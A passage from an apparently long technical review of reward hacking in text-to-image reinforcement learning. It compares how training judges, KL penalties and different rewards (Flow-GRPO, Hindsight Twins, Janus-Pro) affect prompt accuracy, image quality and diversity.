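|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | BLIP-2, the training judge | 83.5 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| TIFA | PaLI, the second judge | 90.1 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| DSG-1k | PaLI, the second judge | 83.4 | 86.3 | 2.9 |
| DSG-1k | Human raters | 70.9 | 74.3 | 3.4 |

On the same TIFA prompts, the gain was slightly larger when scored by PaLI than by BLIP-2. It should have been smaller if the filter had mainly selected images that BLIP-2 scored wrongly. On DSG-1k, the gain was slightly larger in human ratings than in PaLI's scores, which were 12.5 points above the human ratings before training and 12.0 points above them after. This error seriously overstates how good the generator is, but it hardly affects the measured improvement because it stayed nearly constant.

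The human result depends on how people are asked. In a smaller test, three of the researchers compared pairs of images for 200 prompts and chose the better match. With ties split evenly, the tuned generator got 50.08% of the points and the original 49.92%. All three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts, which is why Sun and colleagues recommend detailed questions. The small size of the improvement may also have contributed, since with just under eight questions per prompt, a gain of 3.4 points is about one more right answer for every four images.

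Detailed questions have a drawback too, because they reveal only the faults they cover. The failures that Sun and colleagues list include images that lost texture or had worse shadows after tuning. In one, the picture of a bus matched the prompt better than before, but the bus's shadow looked worse, which a question such as "is there a bus?" can't reveal.

Filtering also puts less pressure on the judge than reinforcement learning does. Once an image passes BLIP-2's threshold, a higher score has no further effect, whereas DDPO and GRPO continue to reward small differences. Filtering also uses fewer rounds. Picking the best of eight images corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.2 nats. If the generator learned to reproduce the selected images perfectly, three rounds would amount to picking the best of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, or 5.2 nats, ignoring the effect of dropping prompts for which no image passes.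 DDPO goes through about a hundred rounds over 25,000 images.

The experiment doesn't measure how much this difference matters. Sun and colleagues did compare methods on the older Stable Diffusion v1.4, which scored 72.0 on DSG-1k before tuning. Their filtering raised the score to 73.2, while DDPO lowered it to 70.0 and DPOK, another reinforcement-learning method, lowered it to 70.3. But DPOK learns from a model of human preferences, not BLIP-2's answers, so the gap may reflect the choice of reward as much as the amount of optimization pressure.

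### The same questions for two judges

PaLI and the human raters answered a different set of DSG-1k questions from BLIP-2, so their gains are not directly comparable with BLIP-2's. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the same questions and changed only the judge. They used GenEval 2, a successor to GenEval that replaces the object detector with questions to a vision-language model.

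The training method Hindsight Twins uses written criticism instead of a numerical reward. Suppose a user asks for four brown monkeys and the generator draws three. A vision-language model identifies the mistake and writes a more explicit prompt. A copy of the generator predicts what to draw from the new prompt, and the generator learns to make the same prediction from the original prompt.

The trouble is that critics rewrite too much. In one example the critic restored the four monkeys but also put them on a mossy log at sunset. Li and colleagues therefore have the critic write its prompt with a gap where the mistake was. They fill the gap once with the correct phrase, "four brown monkeys", and once with what the image actually shows, "three brown monkeys". The log and the sunset appear in both versions, so most of their effect cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. The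 generator learns to predict

v(c) + λ · 2σ · [v(r) − v(r′)],

where v is the direction that the teacher predicts from a noisy image, c is the user's prompt, r is the corrected version and r′ the version with the mistake. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. The noise level σ gives more weight to very noisy images, where the generator settles the layout of the scene.

The critic was Qwen3-VL-32B. The official judge of GenEval 2 is Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model from the same family, so it may share some of the critic's errors. The second judge was InternVL3.5-38B, which answered the same questions. For both judges, the score is a geometric mean over the questions, so a single failed requirement lowers it sharply. These are the results on 400 prompts that Li and colleagues kept out of training:

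| Generator | Official judge, before → after | Gain | InternVL, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | 10.8 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 8.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 11.1 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 12.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 1.9 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 3.0 |

The gain was smaller with InternVL as the judge than with the official judge for one generator, and larger for the other two. The differences are at most about two points, which is about how much repeated training runs vary. These results show no sign that the generators learned to exploit errors specific to the Qwen judges.

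A breakdown by type of question gives a faint hint of a shortfall. In a separate experiment with Qwen-Image, which used the same prompts for training and testing, the official judge measured gains of 15.2 points on attributes such as colour and material, 7.9 on counting and 12.7 on verbs. InternVL measured gains of 13.1, 6.9 and 11.1. The official judge's gains were larger on all three, as one would expect if it shared some errors with the critic. But the differences for counting and verbs are smaller than the variation between runs, and the difference for attributes is only slightly larger than that variation. On the other two types of question, objects and positions, InternVL measured slightly larger gains than the official judge.

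The original GenEval detector, which is not a vision-language model, provides a third check on prompts that the generators had not trained on. Its scores rose from 73.9 to 77.3 for Qwen-Image, from 67.3 to 74.1 for Stable Diffusion and from 76.4 to 77.5 for FLUX. The improvement is therefore unlikely to exist only in the answers of vision-language models.

The two judges also agreed when training went wrong. Li and colleagues compared their method with one that contrasts the critic's full rewrite with a version of the user's prompt edited to match the faulty image. The log and the sunset then appear in only one of the two texts, so they don't cancel. Between the sixth and twelfth rounds of training Qwen-Image this way, the official score fell from 48.4 to 42.9 and InternVL's fell from 61.8 to 57.1. Both scores fell because the generator got worse, so this was not a reversal.

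### A critic that always asks for sunsets

Li and colleagues also tested whether a critic's tendencies carry over to the generator. They instructed the critic to describe every scene as lit by warm, golden sunset light, whatever the user had asked for. This barely affected how it diagnosed mistakes. Given the same images, it made the same pass-or-fail decision as the ordinary critic about 99% of the time. InternVL then separately judged whether each generated image showed a scene lit by sunset light.

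Before training, the sunset rate was between 1.4% and 2.7% for the three generators. Training directly on the critic's rewritten prompts raised it to between 82% and 87%. With Hindsight Twins, it stayed between 1.2% and 2.4%.

The most revealing runs mixed the two approaches. Using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Li and colleagues put the effect of the critic's rewording back into the training target at different strengths:

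| Strength of the rewording | Official judge | InternVL | Sunset rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 35.4 | 2.2 |
| 0 (Hindsight Twins) | 30.2 | 47.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 28.2 | 46.4 | 95.4 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 42.0 | 99.5 |
| 2.0 | 16.0 | 33.5 | 99.6 |

At a strength of 0.5, nearly every image had turned into a sunset. Yet both judges' scores were much higher than for the untrained model and within two points of those for the clean method, so the scores alone gave little reason to suspect a problem. They fell below their starting values only at a strength of 2.0.

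The judges could recognise a sunset, but the benchmark questions don't cover lighting. When Li and colleagues also gave the sunset question to Qwen3-VL-8B, on 12,000 images, its answers had a correlation of 0.98 with InternVL's.

The sunsets came from the wording of the critic's prompts and did not raise the generator's score, so this was not reward hacking. But the result would look the same if a fault that no question covers did raise the score, as a blurred background might by helping a detector. Scores from both judges would improve without revealing the fault.

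Such habits also appear without any special instruction. In one full-strength run with the ordinary critic, only 4.5% of the rewritten prompts mentioned warm light, but 25.9% of the final images were sunsets.

Hindsight Twins also has a side effect. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the ordinary critic, the share of images with a plain, uniform background rose from 62.2% to 76.2% after six rounds and to 82.9% after nine. Li and colleagues count this in the method's favour, since rival methods filled plain backgrounds with scenery. But the prompts didn't specify plainer backgrounds, and some users may prefer scenery.

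### What agreement between judges is worth

Suppose a generator makes 100 images for "six turtles" and 60 of them are correct. Two judges each pass 95% of the correct images and 10% of the wrong ones, so each passes 57 + 4 = 61 images. After training, the generator still gets 60 right, but 20 of the 40 wrong images now have "six" written on them. The writing always fools the first judge, so it passes the 57 correct images, all 20 with writing and 2 of the other wrong ones, for a total of 79.

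If the second judge ignores writing, it still passes 61. The first score has risen by 18 points while the second hasn't changed, which is a clear warning. If the second judge is also fooled by the writing, both scores rise to 79, and their agreement looks like confirmation even though the generator hasn't improved. If training had put a sunset behind every turtle instead, the two scores might not have changed.

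Real judges probably fall between these extremes. If each wrongly passes a share e of the wrong images and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both wrongly pass is

e² + ρ · e(1 − e).

With e = 10% and independent errors, the probability that both judges err is 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 it rises to 5.5%, so even a moderate correlation removes much of the protection. With identical errors it is 10%, and the second judge adds nothing.

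In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the judges' errors may be correlated because InternVL3.5-38B and the Qwen judges have related language components. InternVL3.5-38B comes from a different developer and has a different vision component, but its language component is a Qwen3 model. It is therefore a more independent check than another Qwen3-VL model would be, but less independent than readers might assume from its name. The GenEval detector has much less in common with either, so its agreement is more valuable, even though it checks fewer things.

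The main reason to give two judges the same questions is that any difference between their scores must then come from their answers. When an aesthetic score falls while a preference score rises, as happened with the four wolves, both scores may be accurate because they measure different properties of the image. But if two judges give different answers to the same question, and that question has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. A second judge also takes little enough compute to run throughout training, which would show when a gap between the scores opens and whether it is growing. However, if the researchers use the second judge's score to decide when to stop training, that judge is no longer a held-out evaluator.

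A gap between the scores doesn't show which judge is wrong. A generator that drifts towards cartoons might draw the right number of turtles in a style the second judge has trouble recognising, and the second score would then understate its progress. The starting scores don't help either, because the official judge and InternVL were already 15 to 17 points apart before training. Someone has to look at the images on which the judges disagree. In the turtle example, most of these would have writing on them, and a few minutes would be enough to find the problem.

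Checking only the images on which the judges disagree would miss the errors that both judges make, as well as the sunsets. To find those, a person has to look at a random sample of the images that both judges passed, viewing each one before reading the list of questions.

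## Flow-GRPO: the same detector score with and without a KL penalty

A second judge can reveal errors in the training judge's answers, but not whether a generator had to get worse in some other way to reach its reward. Testing that requires two generators that reached the same reward under different conditions. Flow-GRPO comes closest to this controlled comparison. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open flow model, on the scores of GenEval's object detector, once with a KL penalty and once without. Both runs used the same starting model, reward and prompts, but the run with the penalty took longer.

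### Random steps that leave the distribution alone

An ordinary flow sampler moves from time t to t − h by subtracting h·v from the noisy image, where v is the direction the network predicts. Flow-GRPO's sampler uses

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · [v + (σ_t²/2t) · (x_t + (1 − t)v)] + σ_t √h · ε,

where ε is fresh random noise and σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)) sets its strength. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v looks arbitrary. But if one inserts x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ and v = x₁ − x₀, everything cancels except x₁, the noise in the mixture. At each step, then, the sampler removes slightly more of the estimated noise than usual and puts new noise in its place.

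The extra noise the sampler removes balances the fresh noise it adds. For example, suppose t = 0.5, a = 0.7 and the step is h = 0.1, ignoring the ordinary denoising. The extra removal lowers the standard deviation of the noise in the mixture from 0.5 to 0.451, so its variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. The fresh noise adds 0.049 to the variance, which brings it back to about 0.25. This assumes a perfect estimate of the noise. Liu and colleagues prove the general result for very small steps.

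The constant a sets the noise level, which controls how much the generator explores. On a text-rendering task, training was slow at a = 0.1 and fastest from about 0.7, the value Flow-GRPO uses. With far more noise, the images deteriorated until they all scored zero, and training failed.

### Training prompts, test prompts and one detector for both

Liu and colleagues made the training prompts with GenEval's scripts, which fill templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions. They included more prompts for the tasks on which SD3.5-M did badly. Out of every 17 prompts, seven specified a relative position, five specified a number of objects, and three specified two objects with different colours. One specified the colour of a single object, and one specified two objects without further conditions.

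Flow-GRPO removes every test prompt from the training set, along with variants that name the same objects in a different order. If "a photo of a bench and a bear" is in the test, the generator never trains on "a photo of a bear and a bench". A high test score therefore can't come from memorizing test prompts. But the training and test prompts share templates and object classes, so a generator tested on a prompt for four giraffes may well have trained on a prompt for three.

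Training and testing also use the same scorer, GenEval's detector pipeline, though only the training reward gives partial credit for near misses. A generator that has learned to exploit the detector during training will also exploit it in the test.

### Equal scores, unequal pictures

GenEval's overall score averages the pass rates of its six tasks. It rose from 0.63 to 0.95 in both runs, above the 0.84 that Liu and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the penalty, the pass rate rose from 0.24 to 0.99 for relative position, from 0.50 to 0.95 for counting, and from 0.52 to 0.86 for matching colours to objects.

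Flow-GRPO uses five models to measure image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to GenEval's templates. DeQA, a multimodal language model, rates how badly distortions and damaged textures spoil an image. ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward predict human preferences, and the fifth model scores aesthetics.

| Generator | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
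|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |

Without the KL penalty, all five quality and preference scores ended below those of the untrained model, whereas with it the three preference scores rose and the other two fell slightly. The GenEval scores alone give no reason to prefer either trained model. The detector pipeline doesn't penalise ruined textures and backgrounds as long as it recognises the objects, so its score can't reveal this damage.

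The comparison also shows that reaching a detector score of 0.95 did not require the loss of image quality, since the run with the KL penalty reached it with a DeQA score of 4.01.

The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty may explain why the penalty lowered the reward so little. At β = 0.04, the value Liu and colleagues used, training cuts the odds of an image missing one of four giraffes, relative to a correct image, by a factor of about 500. Two images with equal rewards keep their original odds, so if clean backgrounds were far more common than smeared ones before training, they still are afterward. Without the penalty, those odds can drift. Flow-GRPO rescales rewards within each group and penalizes the KL over the whole denoising path, so the factor of 500 is only a rough guide, but the same reasoning applies.

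The cause of the damage is less clear. Plain or smeared surroundings may have made objects slightly easier to detect, which would be reward hacking. But the generator also trained on rough 10-step images for thousands of updates, and it may have learned some of their flaws. Luo (2026), in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching*, attributes degraded textures in a related family of training methods to this kind of learning. An equally long run with randomly assigned rewards would help separate the two causes.

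Liu and colleagues stress that the penalty did more than stop training early. Stopping the unpenalized run sooner would have preserved image quality but lowered the score, whereas the penalized run preserved quality and reached the same score with more training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping in their language models, but they compared runs at equal distance from the starting model, while Liu and colleagues compared them at equal reward. Both results can hold if the penalized generator reaches 0.95 without moving as far from its starting model. Plotting quality against KL for both image runs would show whether it does.

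A mild KL penalty may even help the main score. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that when a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model was trained on several rewards at once, a penalty of 0.001 reduced early hacking of the preference rewards and improved the final GenEval 2 score.

### Whether the pictures became more correct

The table doesn't show whether the detector's score of 0.95 reflects pictures that really follow their prompts. Liu and colleagues ran three automatic tests that bear on this.

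Flow-GRPO trained a generator on 60 object classes and tested it on 20 others. The overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, counting from 0.53 to 0.86, and position from 0.26 to 0.84. The generator can't have learned a separate trick for each test class, such as a blotch that the detector labels a giraffe, because it never trained on those classes. A trick that works for every class, such as a plain background, would still have transferred.

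The second test used prompts for five or six objects after training on two to four. The pass rate rose from 0.13 to 0.48. This result is harder to explain by exploitation, because no training reward depended on producing five boxes. The generator must have learned something about number words that extends beyond the counts it was trained on, although it still failed about half the time.

The first two tests use the GenEval detector. The third test, T2I-CompBench++, has more varied prompts and its own scorers. It extends the benchmark that Ma and colleagues used for best-of-n search.

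| What the prompt specifies | Scorer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | BLIP, a question-answering model | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | BLIP | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | BLIP | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in the plane (2D-spatial) | UniDet, an object detector | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth (3D-spatial) | UniDet with a depth estimator | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number of objects | UniDet | 0.593 | 0.675 |
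| Other relations, such as holding | CLIP | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The largest gain is in the category whose scorer most resembles the reward. That scorer uses UniDet instead of GenEval's Mask2Former, but both detectors produce boxes, and a rule then compares the boxes' positions. Exploiting errors peculiar to Mask2Former would not raise the UniDet score, but drawing objects whole and well apart would, because it helps any detector. This is not necessarily reward hacking, since a bench clearly to the left of a bear is what the prompt asked for. Positioning objects was also the untrained model's weakest skill and the most frequent in training, so we would expect it to improve most anyway.

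BLIP's answers are less like the reward, and the gains they show are smaller. The gain on shape is the most informative, because GenEval's templates never mention shapes. The small loss on texture is consistent with the slight decline in the DeQA and aesthetic scores. CLIP, which the reward also uses to judge colours, gave almost unchanged scores for other relations, and the training prompts didn't cover those.

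Together, the tests make it very likely that prompt correctness rose a good deal, but they don't show whether it rose by the full 32 points the detector measured.

### Text on signs, and one picture for every seed

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rewards. For text rendering, a language model wrote 20,000 training prompts that ask for a sign with certain words on it, and text-recognition software read the result. The reward is

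r = max(1 − errors / length, 0),

where "errors" is the smallest number of single-letter edits that turn the rendered text into the requested text. A sign that reads "OPPEN" instead of "OPEN" earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The third reward was PickScore, which its developers trained on people's choices between two images for the same prompt.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the reward | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
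|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD3.5-M) | – | text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The text runs repeat the GenEval pattern in a milder form, but the PickScore runs don't. Their quality scores all rose even without a penalty, so the table shows no sign that the unpenalized generator had collapsed to a single style. Different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that the quality scores held up because they overlap with PickScore.

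The table doesn't show the collapse for a more basic reason: all these scorers rate one image at a time, and diversity is a property of a set of images. Suppose a generator's highest-scoring picture for a prompt scores 24 and its other pictures average 22. It can raise its mean score by producing only the first picture, and no scorer that rates single images will penalize the repetition. A KL penalty discourages this, because a generator that always produces the same picture has moved very far from one that produced many. Liu and colleagues illustrate the collapse, and its absence with the penalty, using example pictures, but they don't measure diversity.

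*MEND* (2026) measured diversity using another training method on the same base model, SD3.5-M. After training on PickScore, the diversity measure fell from 0.578 to 0.202, while all six automatic scores rose. Other rewards had the same effect, with diversity ending between 0.18 and 0.31. These figures come from sampling without guidance. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture, and SD3.5-M does poorly without it, so some of the lost diversity may have been variation in the pictures' flaws.

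Training on a preference reward can also make images match their prompts less accurately. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the PickScore-trained Flow-GRPO model scored 0.54 on GenEval, against 0.63 for the base SD3.5-M. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) reports a smaller effect on the much stronger FLUX.2-dev. Flow-GRPO with a preference reward lowered that model's GenEval 2 score from 83.2 to 81.9, while its score on a separate benchmark of overall quality rose slightly.

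### How little reward hacking is "very little"?

Flow-GRPO states in its summary that "very little reward hacking occurred". This refers to the runs with the penalty, and the averages support it. The paper also acknowledges, in its paragraph on limitations, that "occasional reward hacking occurs for certain prompts", but gives no rate. Averages can easily hide such cases. If 3% of the images each lost two points on DeQA and the rest stayed the same, the mean would fall by 0.06, which matches the observed drop from 4.07 to 4.01.

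Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OP-GRPO*, reran Flow-GRPO as a baseline for their own method and recorded an intermediate point as well as the best result:

| Flow-GRPO rerun on GenEval's reward | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.31 | 0.92 | 3.29 |
| After 1,020 steps | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.27 | 1.37 | 3.35 |
| Best result | 0.95 | 4.00 | 5.18 | 1.12 | 3.51 |

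The final scores agree well with the original ones. During training, ImageReward rose and then lost more than half of its gain, ending above where it started, while GenEval kept climbing. UnifiedReward also kept rising, so the two preference models give conflicting evidence about whether the later training did harm. The rerun supports the original claim less well on text rendering, where DeQA fell from 4.07 to 3.83, compared with the final score of 4.06 that Liu and colleagues reported.

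The rerun may not be fully independent. For the GenEval task, its final PickScore and UnifiedReward are identical to the original values, and all six T2I-CompBench++ scores that Zhang and colleagues list for Flow-GRPO match the original to three decimals. Zhang and colleagues omit texture, the only category in which Flow-GRPO had got worse.

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports another pair of generators with matching detector scores. Its retrained version of DiffusionNFT, a faster rival of Flow-GRPO, reached 0.95 on GenEval with a DeQA score of 4.10, slightly above the untrained model's. But its ImageReward score fell from 0.82 to 0.30, lower than in Flow-GRPO's run without a KL penalty. Judged by DeQA alone, this generator would have seemed undamaged. DiffusionNFT trains without guidance, which may account for part of the drop in ImageReward.

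Liu and colleagues report one result for each combination of reward and penalty, six trained generators in all, with no repeated runs, error bars or human ratings. Chance is unlikely to explain the unpenalized GenEval run's DeQA loss of 1.3 points, but it could explain smaller differences. Three research groups measured ImageReward for the untrained SD3.5-M on DrawBench and got 0.82, 0.87 and 0.92. Given that spread, the penalized run's ImageReward gain from 0.87 to 1.03 is suggestive at best.

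The quality scores may not be strictly held out either. Liu and colleagues tuned β to keep the KL small and nearly constant. If they also looked at the quality scores when choosing β, they used the same scores to help select the method and to evaluate it. No person counted the objects in the images, so the study has no gold standard for prompt correctness, only automatic scorers that resemble the reward to varying degrees.

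### Scores of 0.97 and what they leave to measure

Later methods have mostly aimed to speed up training. He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, found that random variation in the first few denoising steps affects the reward most. They add noise at one chosen step and sample the rest deterministically, so any difference in reward comes from that step. Their generator scored 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 updates, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO at the same point. OP-GRPO reached 0.96 by storing the best denoising paths and reusing them in later updates.

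Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised the detector score of SD3.5-M without guidance from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 updates. The method in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* reached 0.97 in 270 updates, while keeping DeQA at 4.09 and raising ImageReward to 1.19. High detector scores are therefore compatible with intact quality scores, though they don't guarantee them.

Score differences between 0.95 and 0.98 mean little without human checks. If the detector pipeline wrongly rejects 5% of correct images, a generator that is always right scores 0.95. One that scores 0.98 must be making images that the pipeline wrongly rejects less often, so the extra points measure a better fit to the detector rather than to the prompt. Most of the remaining failures are in attribute binding. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its best generator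 scores 0.87 on that task and at least 0.97 on every other. The failures could come from the generator or from the colour check. People would have to look at the rejected images to find out which, and at a sample of the accepted ones to see how many are wrong.

Researchers have also moved to GenEval 2, whose prompts combine more requirements. *Flow-DPPO* reports that SD3.5-M scores 12.4 on it before training and 56.6 after Flow-GRPO, and Luo reports 87 for a newer method. Scores are hard to compare between studies. For example, Yu and Lu report 78.0 for the untrained Qwen-Image-2512, while Li and colleagues, who used a geometric mean, report 33.9 for the same generator.

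The newer generators leave more room for improvement on correctness than on preference. Yu and Lu scored 307,772 images from four strong models and found that PickScore values clustered near their ceiling. For pairs of images made from the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2 agreed on the better one only 53% to 57% of the time, barely above chance. A stable preference score is therefore poor evidence that images have stayed correct.

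CAST assigns credit separately for each requirement in a prompt and applies it to the relevant part of the image. It raised FLUX.2-dev's score from 83.2 to 86.0, while Flow-GRPO reached 84.5 with the same reward and budget. Counting remained weak at 70.9. But Qwen3-VL-8B answered the questions for both the reward and the test, just as GenEval's detector was used for both with Flow-GRPO, so these gains need the same outside checks.

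## Janus-Pro trained on four different rewards

The Flow-GRPO runs varied the penalty under a fixed reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) instead varied the reward, keeping the generator and prompts fixed and scoring every run with the same evaluators. A fault that appears under only one reward probably comes from that reward, while one that appears under every reward suggests that all the rewards fail to catch it or that the generator had the weakness before this training.

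### One generator, one set of prompts

Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Each token covers a small patch, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had already trained the 7-billion-parameter version (7B) with GRPO on 6,786 text prompts. Hong and colleagues reused these prompts for about 3,000 training steps, mainly with the 1-billion-parameter version (1B), and repeated the runs with the 7B version.

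One run used HPS (Human Preference Score), a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between generated images. Another used Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any object name as text, not just 80 fixed classes. A third used an output reward model (ORM), a vision-language model further trained to answer "Yes" only if the image fully matches the prompt. The last run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

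Jiang and colleagues use simple rules to compute a reward from the detector's output. If the prompt contains a spatial relation, the relation makes up 60% of the reward, and the share of requested objects that the detector finds makes up the rest. If the prompt gives a number, the reward is 0 unless the count is exact, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0, whereas Flow-GRPO would give it 0.75. For all other prompts, the reward is the share of requested objects found. Colours and materials don't affect the reward. Most images therefore get one of a few reward values.

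### Which scores rose and which fell

Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores during training. For the 1B model they describe this pattern, where a dash marks a combination for which they give no direction:

| Evaluator | HPS run | Detector run | ORM run | HPS + detector run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS, aesthetic score | rise | fall | fall | moderate rise |
| DeQA (image quality) | – | falls | falls | – |
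| Detector, ORM | fall | rise | rise | moderate rise |
| PickScore, VQAScore, UnifiedReward | no steady rise | no steady rise | no steady rise | no steady rise |

They call this mismatch "a direct manifestation of reward hacking". The last row is the best evidence for that reading. PickScore is the same kind of model as HPS, so a real gain in human preference should raise both. If only HPS rises, much of the gain is probably specific to HPS. ORM and VQAScore also measure nearly the same thing, how well an image matches its whole prompt, and again only the score used in training climbed steadily.

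The grid is less complete than it looks, however, because each curve covers a single category of prompts, according to the labels on the poster by Hong and colleagues. The HPS curve uses prompts about objects, the detector curve prompts about positions, and the ORM curve prompts about colours. The VQAScore curve also uses object prompts, on which Janus-Pro may have had little left to gain. With the 7B model, the detector run "fails to improve" HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, which is milder than a decline in those scores.

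The HPS curves also stop at step 1,200 because the run's scores begin to collapse soon afterwards. If HPS collapses with the other scores, the later part of that run is a training failure rather than a Goodhart effect, since a generator that exploits its reward keeps that reward high.

Jiang and colleagues trained the 7B model on the same rewards one at a time and tested the results on T2I-CompBench. HPS alone raised the colour score from 0.64 to 0.81 and the position score from 0.21 to 0.24. The detector alone raised them to 0.74 and 0.30, and ORM alone to 0.78 and 0.33. In these runs, training on a preference score made images match their prompts better on measures separate from the reward, and it raised the colour score more than either reward that targets the prompt. The runs were shorter, at 1,600 steps, and the generator first wrote a plan of the picture in words, but the results still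 make it hard to accept that HPS training harms composition in general.

### Saturated colour, bare scenes and a bear's head

Hong and colleagues found that each reward visibly changed the images. With HPS, colours became vivid and then oversaturated, backgrounds were busy and lighting was dramatic. Adding the detector to HPS did not fix this. With the detector or ORM as the reward, scenes became plain, with the requested objects in the centre.

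The oversaturation is consistent with other reports. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models trained on preference rewards converge on a single style or on overexposed images. The plain scenes resemble the loss of backgrounds in GARDO and Flow-GRPO. But a plain scene can still match the prompt exactly, and a user who wants a cup above a tennis racket may not mind a bare background.

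Hong and colleagues also report lower diversity under the detector and ORM, but give no figure. Jiang and colleagues measured diversity for a combination of rewards using the Vendi Score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains. For ten images per prompt, the score fell from 7.0 to 6.3 after ordinary training. It rose to 8.2 when the generator also learned to write a plan first, because different plans led to different pictures.

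Malformed objects and bodies appeared under every reward. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had extra limbs, and one picture for the prompt "a photo of a person right of a bear" showed a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call these faults structural artifacts and regard them as a blind spot that all the rewards share.

### Clean and flawed images in 202 pairs

A set of 202 image pairs tests the blind spot directly. Both images in a pair answer the same prompt, but human annotators judged one to be clean and the other to have artifacts. A scorer gets a full point if it rates the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

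| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

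A coin toss would rank the clean image first in about 101 pairs, give or take 7, so HPS and DeQA do no better than chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA do clearly worse. This makes it less reassuring that Flow-GRPO's penalized run kept its DeQA score almost intact, because on this evidence an intact score doesn't show whether the images contain errors such as a giraffe with five legs.

The detector and HPS have similar accuracy, 0.58 and 0.53, but they make different kinds of errors. The detector scored 143 of the pairs as ties and ranked 46 of the other 59 correctly, or 78%. It usually misses artifacts, whereas HPS does separate the pairs but ranks almost half of them wrongly.

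The images in a pair differ in more than their artifacts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of an extra limb on each scorer's rating. HPS, for example, may have rated a flawed image higher because of its colours. That would still be a failing in a training reward, which has to compare images that differ in several ways.

### How artifacts can spread without a reward

Training can reinforce an artifact even when it leaves the reward unchanged, because GRPO reinforces whole images. Suppose the generator draws four pictures for "a person right of a bear". In two of them the person is on the right, but one of these people has a bear's head. In the other two, the person and the bear are well formed, but the person is on the left. Under the rules of Jiang and colleagues, the first two pictures score 1 and the others 0.4, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces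 the bear-headed person as much as the well-formed one, and makes the two anatomically sound pictures with the person on the left less likely.

Whether artifacts then become more common depends on whether they occur more often in pictures with the right position. If 30% of pictures have artifacts regardless of position, the share stays at 30%. But suppose the generator produces artifacts in 40% of the pictures with the right position and only 20% of the rest, perhaps because the requested arrangement is harder to draw. If half of its pictures have the right position at the start, 30% of all its pictures have artifacts. Once it always gets the position right, 40% do, even though artifacts never raised the reward.

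HPS hardly ever gives two images the same score, so every group of images pushes the model in some direction. These pushes roughly cancel out in their effect on artifacts. Here too, artifacts can become more common if they accompany something that raises the score, such as a crowded, colourful scene.

### ArtifactReward

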